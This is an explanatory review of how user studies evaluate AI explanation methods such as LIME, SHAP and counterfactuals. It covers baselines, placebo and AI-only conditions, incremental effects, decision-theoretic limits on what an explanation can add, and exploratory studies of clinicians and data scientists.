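# User studies of AI explanations with and without the explanation: baselines, controls and what they show

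## Explanations, trust and the conditions a study can compare

Explainable AI is a branch of computer science that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who use them or are affected by their decisions. An explainable system gives its user an output, such as a prediction or an answer, and an account of why the model produced it. A designer can usually remove this account, called the explanation component, without changing the output. Interest in these components grew quickly in the second half of the 2010s, as complex models spread into lending, medicine and criminal justice, and as lawyers argued over whether European data protection law gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

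In a user study of an AI system's explanation component, people work through a set of cases with the system, and researchers record the participants' decisions and ratings of the experience. The conclusions the study can support depend on which outcome the researchers measure and what they compare the explanation with.

### One prediction, several explanations

Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application from someone who earns £30,000 a year. The bank could explain the rejection in several ways.

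Feature attribution gives each input to the model (a "feature", such as income or credit history) a number for how far and in which direction it pushed the prediction. Two such methods are common in user studies. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of the case, records the model's output for each, and fits a weighted sum to those outputs, giving the most influence to the copies closest to the original. LIME then produces a short list of features with their weights. If a model diagnoses a patient with flu, for example, the list might show sneezing and headache counting towards the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counting against it.

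*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which gives each feature a signed number. These numbers add up exactly to the difference between the model's prediction for this case and its average prediction. A feature's effect can depend on which other features the model already has, so SHAP averages that effect over every order in which the features could be added. In the loan example, using invented figures, the model might give applicants a 70% chance of approval on average and this applicant 40%. SHAP might then assign −20 points to income, −15 to credit history and +5 to the length of the loan.

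A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the model to give another output. In the loan example from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), the applicant learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan, and the bank need not reveal anything about the inside of its model. Ideally the change is the smallest that flips the result, though Wachter and colleagues note that several different counterfactuals may be more useful, since some things are easier for a person to change than others.

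An explanation could also show the applicant similar cases. For a loan task, Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, displayed the three past applications closest to the current one, with the model's prediction for each. Their counterfactual display looked almost the same, a table of three rows with the differing values highlighted, but its rows were altered versions of the current applicant. They also built a rule-based explanation, an "if-then" statement with figures for how reliably the rule predicts the model's output and how many cases it covers.

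Text from a language model is the newest form of explanation. Some of it describes the result of a separate calculation. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), researchers used SHAP to find the three features that mattered most to a prediction, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o turn them into a short written rationale. In a self-explanation, by contrast, the model that gave the answer also writes the reasons, either as step-by-step reasoning before the answer or as a justification afterwards. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, cite earlier work showing that such reasons can fail to reflect the process that produced the answer. Text based on a sound calculation carries a different risk. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025) cites a finding that language-model summaries of LIME output made it sound more plausible without making it more transparent.

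All of these are local explanations, meaning that each concerns one prediction. Ma (2024), in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, distinguishes them from global explanations, which describe how the model behaves overall. Researchers may also show several local forms side by side. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) gave lay people a SHAP display, a counterfactual and a third display for the same credit applicant to study how people misread them.

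### Liking, understanding, trust and performance

People can like an explanation, understand the model better because of it, trust the model more, or make better decisions with it. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review from the explainable-AI programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, designers hope that explanations will improve users' mental picture of the system and their performance, and that appropriate trust will follow. Experiments have found the connections between these outcomes to be rather weak, so a researcher can't measure whichever is easiest to measure and reliably infer the rest.

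Studies usually measure how much people like an explanation with a satisfaction questionnaire. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) defines explanation satisfaction as "the degree to which users feel that they understand" the system, and people can feel this without understanding it. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), Shymanski, Brue and Sen asked 189 people to choose the best age at which to claim US Social Security benefits in made-up cases. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the right answer. One third saw nothing more, one third also read a real explanation, and one third also read a placebo, which looked like an explanation but contained no new information. In the test that followed, where nobody had explanations, people who had practised with real ones made smaller errors than people who had practised with placebos, even though the two groups had rated their explanations equally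 satisfying.

To measure understanding, researchers often ask people to predict what the model will do next. Hong and Roth showed 28 volunteers a yes/no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to guess its answer to an altered version of the question, first without GPT-4's explanation of its answer and then with it. With the explanation, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, and the share of correct guesses rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found much the same pattern in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, a survey of 97 papers with user studies. Explanations raised people's own sense of understanding, but results on tests of understanding were mixed.

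Trust is an attitude towards the AI, which researchers mostly measure by questionnaire. It differs from reliance, which is whether people follow the AI's advice. More trust is not always better, so researchers who count rising trust as success would score an explanation as a failure when it exposes a bad model. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning, 10 trusted the classifier after seeing ten of its predictions, and 3 still did after seeing LIME explanations that highlighted the snow.

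Performance is the quality of the decisions people make with the system's help. Good performance requires people to follow the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), people judged the fat content of meals from photographs, with advice from a simulated AI. Participants preferred and trusted explanations that listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, but they caught more of its mistakes when the explanation was a set of similar plates. Cau and Spano's loan experiment gives weaker evidence of a similar pattern. Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than SHAP charts, yet counterfactuals came closest of the four forms to raising accuracy, though the result just missed the threshold the researchers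 had set in advance.

Studies mix these outcomes partly because of who runs them. In *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020) observe that machine-learning researchers tend to evaluate explanations by computation, while researchers in human-computer interaction study users' trust and understanding, so the two groups may mean different things when they report that an explanation "works".

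### Conditions and comparisons

A condition is the version of the task that a group of participants receives. In the unaided condition, participants decide without AI help. In the AI-only condition, they see the AI's output but no explanation. Other groups may see the output with an explanation or a placebo explanation, or they may see a different system. Comparing different pairs of conditions lets researchers answer different questions.

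| Comparison | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI-only against unaided | Does the AI's output help? | Anything about explanations |
| AI with explanation against AI-only | What does the explanation add? | Whether its content or its mere presence made the difference |
| AI with explanation against AI with placebo explanation | Does the true content matter? | Whether either is better than no explanation |
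| AI with placebo explanation against AI-only | Does something that only looks like an explanation change what people do? | Whether a real explanation would do more |
| AI with explanation against unaided | Does the whole package help? | How much of the benefit comes from the explanation |
| AI with explanation against another system | Which system serves people better? | Which of the differences between the systems matters |

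The incremental effect of an explanation is the difference in outcome between AI with the explanation and AI-only. To measure it, researchers need an ablation, in which they remove the explanation and leave everything else the same. Cau and Spano's design allows this for four kinds of explanation. They divided 288 people among six conditions (unaided, AI-only, and AI with similar examples, SHAP, rules or counterfactuals). The AI-only group saw the same prediction, confidence figure and accuracy figure as the groups with explanations.

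A study's main conclusion can depend on which conditions it compares. In the Social Security experiment, real explanations led to clearly smaller errors than placebos did, but the difference between real explanations and none was not statistically significant. Participants did earn more bonus money for accuracy with real explanations than with none. The comparison with placebos alone would make the explanations seem more helpful than the full results do.

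Random assignment and confidence intervals make such comparisons trustworthy. Random assignment means that chance decides who works under which condition, so apart from the thing being tested, the groups differ only by luck. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the measured effect, calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. For the two-point gain in Hong and Roth's experiment, a rough calculation that treats the 700 guesses in each phase as independent gives an interval from about −3 to +7 percentage points. The data are therefore consistent with either a useful improvement or none.

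That experiment and the husky test share another weakness: both questioned the same people before and after they saw the explanations, and neither randomly assigned some people to see no explanation. This is much better than no comparison, but people also got a second look at the same material, which alone might have made them more confident or more suspicious. A group that looked twice without any explanation would have shown how much the second look mattered. In the husky test, the number of students who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25 out of 27, and a second look probably doesn't explain all of that increase. It is a more plausible explanation for the change in the volunteers' confidence in GPT-4's answers.

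### Three levels of evaluation

Studies also differ in how closely they match the setting where people would use the system. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed three levels, which much of the later literature has adopted.

Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers measure a property of the explanation as a proxy for its quality, such as how few features it uses or how well it matches the model. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to models simple enough that the important features were known, and it recovered more than 90% of them. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such measures most suitable once experiments with people have validated the kind of model in question, or when a method is too immature to test on people. Rong and colleagues cite a count in which only about a fifth of evaluations in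 explainable AI involve human participants.

Human-grounded evaluation tests real people on simplified tasks. Participants might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or say what would have to change to get a different output. Lay people can do these tasks, so studies can be larger and cheaper. Application-grounded evaluation tests real users on real tasks. For example, doctors might diagnose patients with the system's help, or students might take a later test to show whether a homework-hint system taught them anything. This kind of evaluation costs the most, but it gives the most direct evidence that a system does what its designers intended.

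Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped that results at the less demanding levels of evaluation would come to predict results at the most demanding one, and they listed the links between levels as open problems. Buçinca and colleagues tested one such link in 2020. Besides the experiment in which people judged the meals themselves, they ran one with a proxy task, an artificial task that stands in for the real one. In it, 183 participants guessed what the AI would decide about each plate. They trusted and preferred the explanations that showed similar plates, whereas people who had to make the decision themselves trusted and preferred the lists of ingredients. A designer who relied on the proxy task would have chosen the explanations that users liked less in actual use, although these were better for catching errors. Even the "actual" task was an online exercise with a simulated AI, which differs from a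 dietitian's work.

The three levels describe who takes part in a study and what they do, but not which conditions the researchers compare. A study with experienced doctors and real patients can still have only one condition, in which everyone sees the explanation. Researchers can't learn from such a study how participants would have done without the explanation, even if many people take part and rate the system highly. This gap remains in research on the newest form of explanation, language-model narratives. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* criticizes studies of these narratives for often lacking convincing evidence that they help users catch errors better than the AI's output alone.

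Hong and Roth's figures show how misleading a single condition can be. With explanations, their volunteers guessed GPT-4's answers correctly between 40% and 84% of the time, depending on how the researchers had altered the question. The same volunteers had scored between 36% and 82% without explanations, and accuracy changed by no more than six points on any type of question. If the study had tested only the easiest type of question, and only with explanations, it would have reported 84% accuracy without showing that people could reach 82% with no explanation.

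## What the difference with and without an explanation measures

The incremental effect of an explanation is the causal effect of adding it to the AI-only condition. Each person has two possible scores on each case, Y(1) with the explanation and Y(0) with the same information but no explanation. The incremental effect is the average of Y(1) − Y(0).

Nobody can observe both scores for one person on one case, because someone who has seen the explanation can't then decide as if they hadn't. Researchers have to estimate one of the two averages from other people or other cases. *Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) gives the conditions under which this works for any support information, such as a model's prediction, and they apply equally to explanations. Whether someone sees the information must be unrelated to how well they would do, which random assignment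 ensures. The people in both conditions must come from the same population, and what they see on one case must not affect their decisions on another. The recorded score must be the one that the assigned condition would produce. Finally, both conditions must occur for every kind of case, a requirement statisticians call positivity.

A study in which everyone sees the explanation does not meet the last condition. Suppose its participants get 81% of cases right. Without explanations, they might have scored anything from 0% to 100%, so the incremental effect could be between +81 and −19 percentage points. Researchers could narrow this range only by making an assumption, for example that the participants would otherwise have done as well as the group without explanations in an earlier study.

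An average can also hide effects that cancel out. For each kind of case, Giacchetta and colleagues calculate the value of information as the expected error without it minus the expected error with it. In their experiments on benchmark datasets, showing the information only in some cases worked better than showing it always or never. An explanation with an average effect of zero may likewise help people on some cases and mislead them on others.

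The size of the difference also depends on when researchers measure it, since people change as they use a system. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) divides the effect of an algorithm's advice into two parts. The immediate effect is the change when someone who has always worked alone first sees the advice, and the habituation effect is the further change from having had it on every earlier case. Together they make up the difference between people who have always had the advice and people who never have. Of the 274 randomized trials in the paper's review, only 51 dealt with how people change with use.

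Some researchers randomly switch the advice on and off from case to case for the same person. When people decide without the advice, they may already have learned from it or come to rely on it. Wang and Baiocchi show that this biases the estimate if, for instance, people grow steadily more inclined to follow the algorithm. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, similarly warn that the design of a field trial can alter decision-makers' biases and so the measured effect. This is a reason for studies of explanations to keep each participant in one condition throughout.

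### An invented study with four conditions

Suppose researchers randomly assign people to four groups, all of which judge the same cases. The figures are invented.

| Condition | Correct decisions | Gain over the row above | Label for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 70% | – | – |
| AI-only | 78% | 8 points | Prediction |
| AI with placebo explanation | 80% | 2 points | Presence of an explanation |
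| AI with real explanation | 81% | 1 point | Content of the explanation |

If the researchers compared against only the unaided group, they would report a gain of 11 points, and readers might credit all of it to the explanation. The incremental effect is 3 points (81 − 78), and only 1 of those points depends on the explanation being true. Buçinca and colleagues' 2020 meal experiment had counterparts to all of these groups except the placebo group.

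The three gains add up to 11 by simple arithmetic, but calling 2 points "presence" and 1 point "content" assumes that the presence of a real explanation affects people exactly as the presence of a placebo does, and that the effect of the content is added to that. This assumption may be wrong, because people who find something useful in an explanation may stop reacting to its mere appearance. In that case, the content accounts for more than 1 of the 3 points.

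Drug trials rest on the same assumption. Researchers subtract the response to the placebo from the response to the drug, but according to *How Instructions, Learning, and Expectations Shape Pain and Neurobiological Responses* (2023), the result is too high or too low if a drug works differently when patients believe they are getting it. Medical researchers can check this with a balanced placebo design, which separately varies what people receive and what they are told. *Randomised Controlled Trials May Underestimate Drug Effects* (Lund, Vase and colleagues, 2014) used this design with 48 volunteers, who had painful injections with or without an anaesthetic and heard a true or false account of what was in them. An equivalent AI study would include a group that gets real explanations but believes they are filler.

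The 8 points for the prediction also depend on the order of the additions, because the table adds the prediction first. If people who saw only the explanation scored 76%, one could equally say that the explanation was worth 6 points and the prediction 5. SHAP handles the same problem for features by averaging over every order. But putting the prediction first makes sense for someone deciding whether to add explanations to an existing tool, since users will see the prediction either way.

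Some explanations also reveal the answer. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, asked 1,277 people to distinguish Reddit posts written by humans from AI rewrites. Accuracy was 50.2% with the text alone and 51.2% with hints from an ordinary language model about what to look for. It rose to 63.8% when the hints came from a model trained on how earlier participants had responded to hints.

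The hints never stated a verdict, but after the training, 81.4% of the hints for AI-written posts pointed to features that people associate with AI writing. No group saw a verdict alone, so researchers can't tell how much of the gain of almost 14 points came from the explanation and how much from the prediction it implied. When Shu and colleagues gave the original hints to a language model playing the participant, it was right 76.4% of the time. Seeing only that model's verdict might have helped people more than any of the hints did.

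### The most an explanation could add

An effect of 3 points might be nearly all an explanation could achieve on a task, or only a small part of it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2026) uses statistical decision theory, the mathematics of choice under uncertainty, to compare people with an ideal reasoner and tell which is the case.

The starting point is a decision task, which consists of the possible states of the world, the actions the decision-maker can take, a utility (a score for each action in each state), and the probabilities that connect the available information with the states. In one of the paper's examples, the state is whether a patient has a disease and the action is whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise, while doing nothing scores a fixed amount in between. If that amount is 0.2, the best policy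 is to do a biopsy whenever the probability of disease is above 20%.

A signal is anything the decision-maker sees before acting. It can include the details of the case (X), the AI's prediction and the explanation. The ideal reasoner knows all the probabilities, updates them correctly on the signal, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. If R(V) is this reasoner's average score after seeing a signal V, then

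R(V) = average over all signals v of [the highest expected utility of any action, given v].

R(∅) is the score with no signal, when the reasoner can only choose the action that is best on average. The value of the information in V is R(V) − R(∅).

Guo, Ustun and Hullman use these scores to define three quantities. To calculate them for the invented study, suppose half the cases are positive, people make both kinds of error equally often, and the ideal reasoner would get 85% right from the case details.

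| Quantity | Formula | In the invented study |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | R(X) − R(∅) | 85 − 50 = 35 points |
| Human-complementary value | R(X) − R(human decisions) | 85 − 70 = 15 points |
| Behavioural value | People's score with the explanation − their score without it | 81 − 78 = 3 points |

The theoretic value is how much the case details would help someone who used them perfectly. If it is close to zero, no explanation of those details can help anyone much.

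The human-complementary value is the part of this value that people's decisions don't capture. R(human decisions) is the score of an ideal reasoner who sees only what people decided. It can be higher than people's own score, because a reasoner who knew that people were usually wrong would do the opposite of what they chose. In the invented study, the two scores are the same.

The behavioural value is the incremental effect under another name, and it is negative if the explanation makes decisions worse.

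In this example, unaided decisions leave 15 points of room for improvement. The AI-only group's decisions are a stricter baseline for judging an explanation, and they leave 7 points (85 − 78). A 3-point gain from an explanation is therefore more impressive than it looks, because it closes nearly half of the remaining gap.

### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing

LIME and SHAP calculate their explanations from the case and the model's behaviour. An ideal reasoner who has the case details and the prediction, and knows how the method works, could do the same calculation. Seeing the explanation therefore can't raise this reasoner's score. It can't lower the score either, because the reasoner can ignore the explanation. If R is the reasoner's score given the information in brackets, then R(details, prediction, explanation) = R(details, prediction).

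Guo and colleagues prove this with a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, who showed in 1953 that processing a signal can't make it more valuable for any decision. The prediction is also calculated from the case details, so the ideal reasoner doesn't need it either, which is why the formulas above contain only X. Hullman points out in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that the upper limit on performance therefore depends on the task, and swapping one explanation method for another doesn't change it. The proof requires that the explanation add no information beyond the case details. If a bank's model used a payment history that the loan officer never saw, an explanation that mentioned it could help even an ideal officer.

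People can't do all these calculations in their heads. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in code. In classical information theory, the messages contain everything about the enemy's plans, but they are useless to anyone who can't decode them. Computation can therefore "create usable information" for someone with limited computing ability. An explanation may do some of this computation for its reader.

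Guo and colleagues describe two ways that could happen. Some people misread what the case details imply, and may find it easier to connect a short list of feature weights with the right answer. Others have sound beliefs but act on them badly, and an explanation may help them judge when to follow the AI. For example, a loan officer might notice that the model gave great weight to a factor that rarely matters for this kind of customer, and rightly discount its prediction. Both ways require the person to know something about the subject. Someone who doesn't has nothing to check the weights against, and would need an explanation that gives direct information about the answer, such as how likely the prediction is to be correct.

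### A task with little room to improve

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to several tasks. One used data from an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which people had a model's help in judging whether reviews were positive or negative. The explanations highlighted words in the review. Experts chose the words for one version, and automatic methods chose them for the others. Utility was 1 for a correct judgement and 0 for a wrong one.

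The behavioural values lay between −0.02 and 0.01, so the effect of the explanations on accuracy ranged from a loss of two percentage points to a gain of one. The human-complementary value suggests that the effect was this small because the explanations held little useful information that people weren't already using, rather than because the explanations were bad. Better highlighting would probably not have made much difference on this task.

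That diagnosis is less certain than the effects, because it relies on an estimate of how well an ideal reasoner would do. No two reviews are the same, so a naive calculation would let the reasoner memorize the right answer to each one and score 100%. Guo and colleagues therefore group similar reviews together, and they accept a grouping only if the reasoner does at most 0.01 better on the reviews it learned from than on new ones. But grouping discards detail, and participants in the original experiment read the full reviews. Guo and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that a limit calculated from grouped reviews may not hold for those participants, so there may have been more room for improvement than the estimate implies.

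### Testing without explanations first

To check whether explanations have room to improve decisions, researchers need the case details, the right answers and a set of decisions that people made without explanations. They can collect all of these before showing anyone an explanation. In the blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman recommends checking the theoretic value first, then the human-complementary value, and running the full experiment only if both are high.

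An example about house prices in the first version of the paper, by Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025), shows why the second check matters. Knowing a house's age, number of bedrooms and building material reduced the ideal reasoner's average error by 24.2 percentage points. For a reasoner who already had people's own guesses, the same details reduced it by only 9 points, since the guesses reflected much of what the details had to offer. (This version adds the human guesses to both sides of the formula, which allows for people who know things that the listed details leave out.)

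A pilot group's score shows how much an explanation could help only when it is compared with the score an ideal reasoner would get from the same details. If people get 60% right without explanations and the ideal reasoner would get 62%, the task is hard and no explanation of those details will help much. If the ideal reasoner would get 85%, people are missing something, though a particular explanation may still not show them what it is.

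Pilot decisions can also improve the explanation. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, first collected people's unaided guesses of house prices. They used these guesses to identify which features gave the AI's prediction an advantage over people, and highlighted those features in a SHAP table. In the main experiment, 421 people guessed prices alone and then revised their guesses after seeing an AI's prediction. For the AI designed to complement people, the prediction alone reduced their average error by 5.96 percentage points, compared with 5.88 when an ordinary SHAP table was added and 6.94 when the highlighted table was added. The ordinary table therefore made almost no difference, while the highlighted one reduced error by about one additional point.

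The researchers had deliberately created room for improvement by renaming two useful features "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so that the AI could use them but people could hardly interpret them. With a second, equally accurate AI that lacked those features, the highlighted table reduced the error by 5.31 points. The experiment is good evidence that such explanations can help when the AI can use information that people can't, but it can't show how often that happens outside the laboratory.

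Participants also need to know how researchers will score their decisions. Hullman complains that many studies give people one scoring rule, or none, and then analyse the results with another. Someone who thinks that missing a disease is the worst mistake will order many biopsies and score poorly on accuracy. If an explanation made that person more cautious, the researchers would record it as harmful even though it served the person's goal.

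### Explanations for other purposes

To calculate what an ideal reasoner would score, researchers need a true state they can check and a utility they can write down. They can handle some disagreement about the utility, such as when doctors weigh a missed diagnosis differently for younger and older patients. Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the theoretic value under a family of scoring rules, which differ in how sure someone must be before acting, and reporting the lowest result. This doesn't help when the past is a poor guide to the right answer, as it may be for an investor choosing between unusual start-ups.

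The framework also helps little with explanations meant for contesting a decision. It covers an applicant who wants to know what to change to get a loan. The action is then a revised application, and the score depends on how close the model's new output comes to the desired one. But an applicant who contests the rejection argues that the bank used a fact it should have ignored, or that its rule is unfair. The applicant and the bank then disagree about what a good decision would be, so the formulas have no neutral utility to use.

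Readers raised similar cases in the comments on Hullman's post. One imagined a loan officer who learns that the model rejected an applicant because being trans made the applicant's job less secure, and who grants the loan anyway. If the bank measures only repayment, the explanation may count as harmful, even though the officer fully understood it and objected to judging the loan by repayment alone. Another reader argued that a radiologist who is responsible for a diagnosis may reasonably refuse a tool whose reasoning they can't review, so explanations could be worth having even if accuracy falls somewhat. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where the stated decision problem is the wrong one.

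Researchers can still compare people with and without explanations in these situations. They could randomly give some rejected applicants the bank's reasons and others only the decision, then count how many in each group appeal and how many appeals succeed. The difference would be the effect of adding the reasons, but researchers would have no ideal score to judge whether it was large or small.

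## Exploratory studies of how people use explanation features

Before researchers can compare people with and without an explanation, they need some idea of what the explanation might change. They often get this from an exploratory study, in which they observe how people use a system and form hypotheses from what they see, but make no comparison that could test them. Such studies can uncover misreadings that a designer might not think to ask about. They also produce click counts, usage times and favorable comments from users, but without a comparison these do not show that the explanations helped.

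### What each method records

In a think-aloud session, participants say what they are thinking as they work, and researchers analyse the transcripts. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, used this method with 26 people who predicted incomes and classified biographies with an AI's help. Participants overruled the AI because they already felt sure of another answer, thought the explanation relied on poor evidence, or suspected that the AI handles that kind of case badly. With only a record of final decisions, the researchers could not have distinguished these reasons. But having to talk may have made participants think harder than usual, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, and the method doesn't reveal where people's intuitions came from.

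In a contextual inquiry, a researcher watches someone do their own kind of work with realistic materials and asks about it as they go. Interviews can cover more, including problems that would never come up in an hour's session, but they record what people remember and believe about their work, which may differ from what they do.

A design probe is a working prototype that researchers build mainly to find out how people would use it. Gamut, a 2019 probe, gave data scientists an interactive display of a model. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) report in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* that the data scientists used Gamut's counterfactuals mostly to compare and explore predictions.

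Software can also log every click, cursor movement and pause. Logs don't depend on memory, but they record only that an explanation was on the screen, and people may not have read it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, discovered this by accident while testing hypotheses about trust with 283 people, who predicted whether university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion (with an explanation in most groups), and then made a final choice.

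Spillner and colleagues dropped their original research questions and published an exploratory analysis instead. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation. The researchers had also hidden an instruction in one explanation as an attention test, and 87% of the people who saw it failed to follow it. People probably read more than this result suggests, because the instruction was in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. People spent roughly half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them.

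### Data scientists who misread the charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) used several methods to study how data scientists use explanation tools. They first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about what goes wrong when they build models. Each interview lasted about 40 minutes. The researchers identified six common problems, most of them faults in the data.

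The researchers then built these problems into a contextual inquiry. Eleven data scientists each received a dataset of US incomes from 1994, a model trained on it and a randomly assigned explanation tool. Five used SHAP charts, and six used a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate effect for each feature, so that each effect can be drawn as a curve. Participants answered ten questions, six of which were about the problems.

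| Problem | What the researchers did | Participants who noticed (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Set age to 38, the average, for 10% of high earners | 4 |
| Change over time | Asked whether the 1994 model would work on current data | 10 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different labels | 1 |
| Redundant features | Included education in two forms | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Cut weekly working hours into arbitrary bands | 3 |
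| Too few cases to learn from | Asked for improvements based on 20 wrong predictions | 8 |

On average, participants noticed about 2.5 of the six problems, even though Kaur and colleagues counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. But participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One concluded of the artificial spike at age 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Some trusted the tool because it was popular, or because they had never seen a model drawn that way. Two participants, by contrast, made little use of the tool, whose numbers they found unclear.

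Every participant in the inquiry had a tool, so we can't tell from the counts whether the tools helped. A data scientist could doubt a 1994 model without looking at a chart, and participants might have noticed the other problems more or less often with a plain table instead.

In the last stage, 197 data scientists took a survey based on the same data and models. Kaur and colleagues randomly assigned them to one of the two tools, and to either real charts or scrambled ones that showed the least important features as the most important. People who saw scrambled charts had less confidence in the model, but they were about as likely as the others to consider it ready for use, and few people in any group voiced suspicions. Across all four groups, about two thirds rated the model favourably for deployment. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the scores in the chart for a single prediction meant,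 and 1.9% could do so for the other two kinds of chart.

The survey was a controlled experiment that compared real charts with scrambled ones, and one tool with the other, but it had no group without charts. This limits the evidence for the paper's best-known conclusion, that data scientists over-trust such tools. It is well established that participants misread the charts, because they had to state what the charts meant and mostly couldn't. It is less clear that the charts made them too willing to deploy the model. One participant justified deployment by the model's good performance figures, and others might have done the same if they had seen only those figures.

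### Clinicians using AICare

A recent hospital study raises the same difficulty with richer data. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested AICare, a system that predicts dialysis patients' risk of death and the risk of premature birth in multiple pregnancies. It plots the patient's risk over time, lists the factors that matter most to the prediction, and adds a short recommendation from a language model. Users can click a factor to see its history or hover over the curve to read values.

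Sixteen clinicians, including nurses and medical students, each assessed ten real cases, five with AICare and five with a static summary of the patient's record. The researchers randomly assigned which came first. With AICare, the clinicians reported a lighter mental workload, and their average confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.71 out of 5.

Only twelve clinicians, nine senior and three junior, had usable screen recordings. The seniors hovered over the risk curve more often (2.13 times on average, against 0.60) and moved more often between the patient's history and current status. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as "adversarial verification", with the seniors testing the AI's logic while the juniors used the display as a scaffold for their own analysis. The interviews offer some support, since one chief physician described using the tool to check her own line of thought. But several clinicians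 also called the curve messy or overwhelming, so the seniors may have hovered over it because they found it confusing. With only three juniors, one unusual person could also account for much of the difference.

The accuracy results are even more limited. Zhu and colleagues report that eight clinicians from one hospital were right in 72.5% of cases with AICare and 62.5% without. Each made five decisions in each condition, so the gap is 29 correct decisions against 25, which is well within the range of chance (p = 0.619). The five seniors did better with AICare, while the three juniors got two fewer of their 15 decisions right with it. The model alone was right on eight of the ten cases from that hospital.

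Even a large and clear gain would not have shown that the explanations helped, because the static summary also lacked the AI's prediction and the study had no AI-only condition. The clinicians became more confident with AICare, but we can't tell which part of it caused this. Any change in their accuracy was too small to detect in so few decisions.

### More exploration without more understanding

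An experiment by Kölmel and colleagues in Karlsruhe shows that how actively people explore a model can differ widely from how well they understand it. They gave 64 students an unfamiliar model with features labelled only A to F, so that nobody could guess the answers from general knowledge. The students had 30 minutes to work out which features drove the model's output, and could pick from ten cases and ask for as many sets of counterfactuals as they liked.

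The researchers randomly assigned the students to three versions of the tool. In one, the settings for generating counterfactuals were fixed. In another, the software changed the settings at random with each request. In the third, students used sliders to choose which features the counterfactuals should tend to change or leave alone. Afterwards, everyone took a test on which features mattered, what the model would predict for new cases, and what would reverse a prediction.

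| Average | Fixed settings | Random settings | User-controlled settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration (cases picked plus sets requested) | 62.6 | 98.6 | 124.1 |
| Test of understanding (out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Self-rated understanding (out of 7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Frustration (higher is worse) | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

Students with sliders explored about twice as much as students with fixed settings but scored no better on the test. They also felt they understood the algorithm less and reported more frustration. If Kölmel and colleagues had built only the slider version and logged its use, they could have reported high engagement and good test scores, and readers might well have credited the sliders.

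The experiment doesn't rule out an effect of control on understanding. Assuming groups of equal size, a rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of sliders against fixed settings runs from about −1.2 to +0.6 points on the ten-point test. The model was also simple and scores were high in every group, which left limited room for improvement. The experiment can't show whether the counterfactuals themselves helped, because all three groups saw them.

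### From use to benefit

When an explanation is optional, the people who open it differ from the people who don't. Suppose half the users of a system are experienced and get 90% of cases right, the other half are novices and get 70% right, and the explanation has no effect on anyone. If 80% of the experienced users and 20% of the novices open it, the system's logs will contain a 12-point difference in accuracy that the explanation didn't cause, with the people who open it right 86% of the time and the rest 74%.

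The bias can also make explanations look harmful. In the dropout study, final choices that took less than two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, and those that took more than twenty seconds were right 66.8% of the time. Reading explanations may have done no harm, since people probably spent longer on the cases they found difficult. Statistical adjustment for experience or difficulty helps only to the extent that researchers have measured the relevant factors.

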